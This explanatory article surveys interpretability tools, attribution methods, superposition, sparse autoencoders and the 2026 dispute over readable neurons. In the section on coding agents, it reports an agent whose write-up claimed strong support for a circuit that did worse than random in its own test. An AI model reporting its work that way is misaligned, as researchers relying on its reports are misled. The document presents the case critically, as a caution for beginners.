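A person can take a first look without programming by using the website Neuronpedia. Visitors can browse features that researchers have already extracted from open models, see which texts activate them and try steering a model with them, but only for the models the site covers. The software behind the site is now public. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports that this software offers 34 standard points for reading or changing a model and processes DeepSeek-V4-Flash over 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard library. Another tool, *vLLM-Lens* (2026), ran 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on one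 GPU, but is somewhat less flexible.

### How much memory it takes

Weights usually take 2 bytes each, so a model with 7 billion of them needs 14 GB and fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. The smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, needs about 0.25 GB and runs on a laptop. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, would need about 1,340 GB at the same precision. It uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, but different tokens need different ones, so all of them have to be available.

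Saving activations adds to this. For 1,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, the residual stream takes

1,000 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.26 GB

Attention patterns grow faster, because every head compares every token with every other. With 32 heads per layer, the patterns take about 2 GB for 1,000 tokens and 205 GB for 10,000. For a million tokens, the residual stream alone takes 262 GB, but a single layer of it takes about 8 GB, so beginners who run out of memory can often fix this by saving less.

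### What to learn first

Nanda recommends spending no more than a month on the basics before starting research. The learner writes a small transformer from scratch and then learns to code a few core methods, including activation patching and probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from activations. The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, before moving to longer projects in sprints of a week or two. A beginner can wait to read the literature in full, choose an important question, or do anything that needs a lot of computing power. At first, a beginner needs to be able to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features, but not to train one. Nanda suggests that people who are unsure whether they would like the field try a small project over a weekend.

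University courses also start with transformers but differ in what they teach next. Stanford (2026) teaches input attribution, which scores how much each part of the input mattered, in week 2, followed by probes and then causal methods. Northeastern University (2026) starts with translating middle layers into words and steering models, and doesn't cover input attribution until week 7. Circuits, the connected sets of components that carry out a computation, come in week 8. In the Bau Lab's *Prologue* (2026), David Bau explains that exploratory tools come first so that students can begin research while they learn. Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a separate course, teaches probing and patching right after transformers. The order of the methods therefore seems to matter less than knowing how a transformer works before using any of them.

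The projects can be modest. Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* asks students to reproduce one key figure from a published paper and explain it clearly enough for a classmate to follow.

ARENA, a London training programme for AI safety researchers, gives a rough idea of the time involved. In the *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* (2026), 26 participants estimated that learning the programme's five weeks of material on their own would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. Only one of the five weeks covered transformers and interpretability, and participants' average rating of their own interpretability skills rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10 over the programme. But ARENA had chosen them from 571 applicants, partly for their programming ability, so a typical beginner would probably need longer.

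### What coding agents have changed

By 2026, writing code had become much less of an obstacle. ARENA used to tell students to do its exercises without AI, but *New ARENA material* (2026) leans towards using language models to move faster and doing by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. nnsight comes with add-ons that teach coding agents how to use it, and Lin expects most people to use Neuronpedia's software through an agent.

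Agents are less reliable at deciding what an experiment shows. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 84 small transformers whose workings were known in advance. The study left out the best-known published circuits because a model might remember the answer. When told which components mattered, the best agent assigned 79% of them to the correct role from a set of five. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. The stronger models usually began with sensible hypotheses and went wrong later, through incomplete tests or code that crashed.

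In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had ten agents search 131,072 features of a Gemma model for the one that best matched a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The best agent's features scored 92.9 out of 100 at distinguishing matching texts from others, close to the 98.9 for features that experts had picked. But when the team added the chosen features to the model's activations to change what it wrote, the best agent's features scored 31.5 and the experts' scored 57.8. This second score counted only the improvement over both the unmodified model and a random change of the same size to the activations. The agents often misread their own measurements.

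*The Story is Not the Science*, a 2026 study, describes a more blatant case of the same problem, in which the write-up of one agent's project claimed strong support for a circuit that had performed worse than random in the project's own test. A beginner who can't read the code or doesn't know what a random baseline is for could easily accept such a claim. Experts face a similar problem. Bau asked an agent to improve a 780-line program for drawing fractals and got back more than 18,500 lines. The new program worked very well, but he understood perhaps a tenth of it.

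*New ARENA material* includes exercises on how experiments fail. In one, students get a steering experiment that doesn't work and have to find out what is going wrong inside the model.

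## Which parts of the input did the decision depend on?

Input attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the network's output. The parts may be the words or documents in a prompt, or the pixels of a photograph. For photographs, researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map called a saliency map. Most attribution methods need only the network's outputs or gradients, so people can use them without understanding the network's internals.

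The methods often disagree about how much each input contributed to the output. They disagree even for the smoke alarm, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), when both sensors are fully on and y is 1.

### Five methods, one alarm

Occlusion hides part of the input and measures how much the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across photographs to check whether a classifier was finding the object or relying on the background. For the alarm, occlusion means switching off one sensor at a time, as in the earlier test. Since y stays at 1, each sensor scores 0. Switching off both lowers y to 0, so the pair scores 1.

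The plain gradient is also 0 for each sensor, because y is flat when both are on.

Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over a whole path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. They then move in a straight line to the actual input. If F is the network, x the input and b the baseline, the score for input i is:

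(x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

The integral is the average gradient as α goes from 0 to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the points on the path are (α, α), so y = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α). The gradient for each sensor is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Each reading rises by 1 from the baseline, so each sensor scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, which is how much y rose from the baseline to the input. This property is called completeness. Because the scores divide up the change from the baseline, a different baseline can give different scores. With a baseline of (1, 0), where y is already 1, both sensors score 0.

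Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts with every input at its baseline, switches the inputs on one at a time, and credits each with the change it makes. It then averages each input's credit over every possible order. Whichever of sensors 1 and 2 is switched on first raises y from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.5. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses Shapley values in SHAP, a framework that unites several earlier attribution methods. It proves that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only the one based on Shapley values has a certain set of desirable properties. But ten inputs have 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually has to approximate the values.

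Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two readings, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first reading, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either reading alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

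*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which creates variations of the input, records the network's outputs and fits a simple linear formula to them, using the slopes as scores. Fitting the alarm's four on-off combinations with equal weight gives 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, so each sensor scores 0.5, although the formula wrongly predicts 1.25 when both are on. LIME normally gives less weight to variations that are further from the original input. If (0, 0) counts a quarter as much as the other three combinations, the scores fall to 0.29, and if every variation differs only slightly from the input, they are 0. LIME also picks its variations at random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty in the result.

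| Method | Question about each sensor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | How much would y fall if only this sensor were off? | 0 |
| Gradient | How fast would y change if this reading changed slightly? | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the rise in y came from this sensor as both readings rose together? | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | How much does switching this sensor on add, averaged over every order? | 0.5 |
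| LIME, four equal cases | What slope fits y best across the on-off combinations? | 0.5 |

The zeros do not mean that the alarm ignores its sensors, and the 0.5 does not mean that switching one off would halve y.

### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

A convincing outline of a bird in a saliency map may come from the photograph rather than from anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back towards the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change.

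Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same. Maps from the plain gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible, but the scores' signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, stopped matching the original ones almost immediately. The formula multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise.

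In a second test, the team trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no neural network, produced pictures much like some of the saliency maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A method's failure on photographs of single objects therefore doesn't show that it fails on other images or tasks. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is accurate, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

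### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. One study of cancer trials, for example, took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences are unsafe for any method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score its own function would give it.

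Two small networks with a single input show the problem:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from a baseline of 0 to 1, the outputs of f and g both go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. But raising x a little further raises f and lowers g, which peaked at 1.5 when x was 0.5. The score alone doesn't show which network produced it. The gradients at x = 1, which are 1 for f and −1 for g, would distinguish the two.

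Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any score and any behaviour near the input. They assume that the baseline extends outside the range of changes in question and that the networks are flexible enough to change their behaviour between the two, as ordinary ReLU networks are. So no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee better results than guessing. For example, a rule guaranteed to detect an input's influence at least 80% of the time will also report an influence at least 80% of the time for some networks where the input has none.

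This is a worst-case result, and training might not produce the networks behind it. The team therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

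The theorem does not cover linear models, where most methods give the right answer. The gradient is also still reliable for small enough changes to the input, and anyone can still change the input and run the network again. The team calculated that about 20,000 runs can show whether a ten-pixel watermark affects an output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the output cannot change too steeply.

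Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If two sensors always agree, two training runs may produce networks that rely on different sensors, and a ranking that is right for one network is then wrong for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and confirms the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests scoring groups of inputs instead. This works well for the alarm, where occlusion scores each sensor 0 but the pair 1.

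Defenders of attribution reply that a method only has to suit the question someone is asking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every method rests on choices, such as the baseline, and that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct until those choices are stated. An owner who wants to know whether unplugging sensor 1 would stop the alarm needs occlusion, while two sensor makers splitting the bill for a false alarm might prefer Shapley values. This reply answers the objection that the scores are meaningless, and Bilodeau and colleagues also advise defining the task first. But if the question is what a particular change would do, it is often simpler to make the change and run the network than to interpret a score.

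### Language models and long prompts

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Integrated gradients usually takes a vector of zeros or a padding token as its baseline, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models aren't trained to treat either as missing information. Other methods remove whole sentences or passages. *ContextCite* (2024) works much like LIME. It runs the model on random subsets of the context, records the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a linear formula to the results in which most sentences get a score of zero.

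All these runs make removal compute-intensive. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses removals only once, to learn how well each attention head's weights predict the effect of deleting text. Its method, AT2, can then attribute a new answer to parts of the input using only the attention weights the model already computes. AT2 performed about as well as repeated removal with a fraction of the compute. Simply averaging attention over all heads was quite inaccurate in some cases.

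The usual way to compare methods is to remove the highest-scoring parts of the input and measure how far the output falls, but *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods for images depends on what replaces the missing pixels. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares methods only when each keeps the same amount of the input. Simple methods can also score well for the wrong reason. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), string matching did well on one measure because it picks sentences that share words with the answer.

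A language model may also already know what a passage tells it. If its memory is enough to answer the question, removing the passage changes little. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three open models of 8 to 32 billion weights on cybersecurity texts. They asked 1,987 questions, each with three passages from those texts and three from texts the models had not seen in that training. Three of the four attribution methods tested, including ContextCite, tended to give lower scores after the training. When the team used the scores to identify which passages the model had trained on, the best method was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

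Trinh and colleagues treat the low scores as a failure, because a reader checking an answer wants to find the passages that support it. But a low score is correct for someone who wants to know whether deleting a passage would change the answer. It doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant.

Attribution is also harder in conversations with agents, because the model's own earlier messages come between the evidence and the answer. In an example from *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), an airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Single-pass attribution scores the message just before this one highest, but that message confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. The claim rests on the customer's health problem, mentioned five turns earlier, and on an insurance entry in a much older search result.

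Tokengeist repeats the attribution for each message it finds, until it reaches something from the user or the system prompt. On airline and retail conversations, this raised the share of true sources found from 18% to 87% on average for the two strongest attention-based methods. Repeating the attribution also beat a single pass for the other methods tested, including a simple one that looks for earlier messages with similar meanings. However, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages, while the attention came from smaller open models. The results therefore show where the information in a transcript came from, but not what made GPT-4.1 write the claim.

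*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images. It adds each input part's direct influence to its indirect influence through the reasoning text, so that it does not attribute the answer entirely to the last few reasoning steps.

### How the input was used

Knowing that an input mattered doesn't tell us how the network used it. The second alarm network described earlier always gives the same output as the first, so occlusion, gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME all give the two networks identical scores. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and consider it a virtue, because the scores should not depend on irrelevant details of how a network is built. But forcing the hidden neurons to 0 sounds the first alarm and silences the second, a difference that no input score can predict.

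In the prompt "The capital of Japan is", a high score for "Japan" is equally consistent with a network that identifies the country and then retrieves its capital, and with one that has only learned to write "Tokyo" whenever "capital" and "Japan" appear together. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) contrasts attribution with mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to translate a network's computations into algorithms that people can follow. Researchers can also apply gradient-based scores to internal components, but they first have to choose which components to score.

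## Does a network think in neurons, or in something else?

Neurons are the obvious components to score. Each one outputs a single number, and a network would be much easier to understand if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* quotes Elhage and colleagues' description of this ideal, an image classifier in which one neuron fires only for red, another for a left-facing curve and another for a dog's snout. From about 2020, much of the field came to believe that real networks are nothing like this, and researchers built tools to extract better units. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped to establish that view publicly abandoned it.

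### The neuron for cats and cars

Feature visualisation is an early method for finding what a neuron in an image classifier responds to. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. The picture starts as random noise, and each step uses the gradient to alter the pixels slightly so that the neuron's activation rises. After many steps, the picture may show a curve, a patch of fur or a wheel. Researchers usually compare it with the real photographs that activate the neuron most, because an optimised picture can be too strange to interpret.

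One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Such neurons are a problem for anyone building a mental model of the network, because someone who sees that this one is active can't tell whether the picture contains a cat or a car. Switching it off may also affect how the network handles both.

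There is still good reason to expect neurons to be meaningful, because ReLU acts on each one separately. It turns the activations (5, −5) into (5, 0), but it would change the same vector differently if the axes were rotated. The residual stream has no such special axes. A programmer could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and end up with essentially the same network. There is therefore no particular reason to expect single entries in the stream to be meaningful.

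### Superposition

For years, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show when training produces these overlaps.

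The network takes a list of feature strengths, x, compresses it into fewer numbers, h, and tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every column, which gives a reading for each feature. The bias b can then lower the readings, and ReLU removes any that are negative. Training minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance I of its feature:

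loss = average over inputs of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Five features can't all have perpendicular directions in only two dimensions. The solution the network learned depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

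Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and cos 72° is 0.31. Corners that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, and all directions have length 1, the five readings are:

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

A bias of −0.31 cancels the two false positive readings, and ReLU removes the negative ones. The bias also lowers the reading for feature 1 from 1 to 0.69, but making the directions about 1.2 times as long and changing the bias to −0.45 brings it back to 1. The network then perfectly recovers any feature that is active alone at full strength.

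The network does badly when certain pairs of features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, each largely cancels the other's reading, and both add a little to the reading for feature 2, which lies between them. The network outputs 0 for features 1 and 3 and 0.45 for feature 2, so it misses both features that are present and detects one that is absent.

Whether the pentagon is worth these errors depends on how often features coincide. Suppose that all five are equally important and that each is either fully present or absent, independently of the others. The alternative is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average for the other three. The expected squared errors are:

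| Chance that each feature is present | Two features stored | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.0013 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |

Most properties of text are rare. Few sentences mention Japan, and fewer contain DNA sequences. *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, a forum comment, argues that a network trained for long enough on a complex problem with sparse features would be inefficient without some superposition. The commenter, who came from mathematics, found it more surprising that single neurons ever match features.

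But polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition. Suppose a network represents cats and cars along the perpendicular axes from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons then respond to both cats and cars, although the directions don't overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. The others are features that the network represents nonlinearly, and representations that combine parts without separate features. The toy model can't show which explanation applies to a real network, because its designers chose the features and fed them in one by one.

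### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of overlapping features, the next problem is to work out which ones are in it. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to do this. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They first run the original model on a great deal of text and save the activations, a, from one place inside it. The autoencoder then processes each activation in two steps:

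encoder: f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)

decoder: â = W_d f + b_d

The encoder gives every dictionary item a score, and ReLU sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder has a direction for each item and adds these directions together in proportion to their scores. Training adjusts both parts to minimise:

loss = |a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the scores, weighted by λ. Many later versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the highest scores.

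Without a sparsity penalty, the choice of which items an activation contains would be arbitrary. If five directions of length 1 point to the corners of a regular pentagon, direction 1 equals about 1.62 times the sum of its neighbours, directions 2 and 5. An activation along direction 1 could therefore be one unit of item 1, or 1.62 units each of items 2 and 5. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the scores add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty favours the first.

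The same preference for fewer items can produce a wrong answer. If features 2 and 5 are both present at strength 1, their sum points along direction 1, and the description with the fewest items is 0.62 units of item 1. The autoencoder would then attribute the activation to a feature that isn't there. Such exact coincidences are much less likely in thousands of dimensions, but the method still relies on the assumption that the description with the fewest items is the one the network uses.

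Researchers then label the features, usually by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) found features for Arabic script and DNA sequences in a small one-layer transformer. A year later, the company extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers set this feature to a high value, the model's responses mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations. The label therefore predicted both which inputs activated the feature and what happened when researchers changed its value.

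### How much the dictionaries missed

If a dictionary captured everything in an activation, replacing the activation with its reconstruction would not change the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate was for an autoencoder at a single layer, but tracing a computation requires them at several.

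Bushnaq thought the usual way of reporting results hid the problem, because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. In the discussion that followed, Leo Gao basically agreed, but also wanted autoencoders judged on whether researchers can explain when each item activates. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that converting loss into computing power is difficult and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

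Nanda's team then tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detectors had not seen in training (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). Detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes trained directly on the activations, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team scaled back its research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader change of strategy, from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that the team can try to solve directly.

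A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to know what to look for. An autoencoder can also find properties that nobody thought of. A benchmark for detecting harmful intent is a fair test of how well autoencoders detect a known property, but it doesn't measure how well they find unexpected ones.

Results on steering, or changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations, are also disputed. The Stanford web page *Methodological disaster zone* mentions two papers with contradictory titles. AxBench reports that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", and the reply is called *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic worry, that several methods, including autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

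### The case that neurons were readable all along

Disappointment with autoencoders made neurons attractive again, since they require no second network. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Sparsity, or needing only a few active units to account for a computation, was supposed to be the main advantage of autoencoders.

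Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, then made a much stronger claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) dates to 15 October. He co-authored the 2020 article that made the best-known case for superposition, and he argues in the essay that its evidence was misread.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, which looked like superposition. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely interpretable. Small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. Under superposition, a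 network short of neurons should instead have combined cars with unrelated things.

The 2020 article also showed a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no second published example of the right kind.

The essay contrasts old and new measurements of neurons in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A 2023 OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Neurons in such models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the essay treats these two "poles"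 separately. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect something related, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now believes that even the cat and car neuron responds to something common to both, a V shape.

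The retrained InceptionV1 is good evidence that a network of that size doesn't need tangled neurons. It is weaker evidence about the original network, because the change of architecture could have removed superposition as easily as some other fault. To address this, Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least readable neurons, which turned out to be spreading into neighbouring territory.

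Cammarata notes that the percentages for language models depend on what counts as one job, and warns against treating them as precise. For example, an audit tool gave a *Titanic* neuron some unrelated jobs because it checked only the preceding text, and the neuron often fires when the next word is "boat". Corrections like this are reasonable, but someone who keeps looking for a connection between two things will often find one. Recursive generalization is especially hard to rule out after the fact. A person who knew only that a neuron detected "iy" would not have predicted "do it yourself", even though the connection makes sense in hindsight. A label is useful for a mental model only if it predicts activations that the labeller hasn't seen.

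### Testing descriptions of neurons

Automated descriptions let researchers test labels on a large scale. In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description. A model then used only that description to predict the activations on other passages, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real values. A single sentence describes a polysemantic neuron poorly, so *NeuronScope* (2026) separates a neuron's activations into several meanings and revises each description after checking it against the activations. On three open models, its descriptions predicted activations better than descriptions from methods that make only one attempt.

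*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical case for the Goodfire essay. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP consists of many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In their first experiment, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on every forward pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0, that increase would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%.

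To find out what the strong activations do, the team traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the cases that worked alike into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their conclusion is more modest than the essay's title.

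AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in several ways:

| Test | What a model had to do with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell passages where the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | Predict strong activations token by token, to stand in for the real ones | Undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron |
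| Input synthesis | Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of text |

Detection is the easiest of these tests. Random text seldom resembles the text that activates a given neuron, so a vague description may be enough. The accuracy would also look less impressive in everyday use. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, a detector that is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires, will raise about 50 false alarms for every real activation. Simulation is much more demanding, because the predicted activations have to work in place of the real ones inside the model. But the simulation test covers only strong activations, where the descriptions are most accurate.

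All these tests measure when a neuron fires. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also looks at the effect of that firing. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so its effect can be consistent even if its triggers are not. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and in both cases the neuron pushed the model towards "John". An existing automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention the name.

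In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact in the model's output usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. A person would have to understand a group of neurons to predict the answer, though each neuron could still be readable.

A companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on the kind of practical task where autoencoders had struggled. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than probes trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Probes are therefore usually better for detection when labels are available, but neurons are a low-effort alternative when they are not.

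### What the critics dispute

Several prominent researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and acknowledged open questions about how much combinations of neurons matter.

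Hilton's percentage is hard to check because there is no agreed measure of understanding, but there is concrete evidence for the pessimism. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights, and a substantial effort to understand one with 432 has failed. This doesn't contradict Tigges and colleagues, because labelling the parts of a network is different from explaining how they produce its output. It does suggest that explaining the output will remain difficult after the parts have been labelled.

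The most specific challenge concerns scale. Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured it in 23 open models by finding how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose steeply:

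| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line label, reading 286,000 labels at one per second would take 79 hours, and that would cover only one token. Readable neurons are therefore not enough to give a person a mental model. Someone still has to find the few neurons that matter for a particular question, or a simpler pattern that covers many of them.

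inneratom-ai also suspects that mixture-of-experts models make neurons look tidier than they are. A neuron in an expert that receives only certain kinds of token will seem selective because the router has already sorted its inputs. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The check doesn't yet cover the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

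Another criticism is about the test material. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations should be most valuable in unfamiliar situations, and proposes trying the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safety training and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. As a useful minimum standard, the post suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

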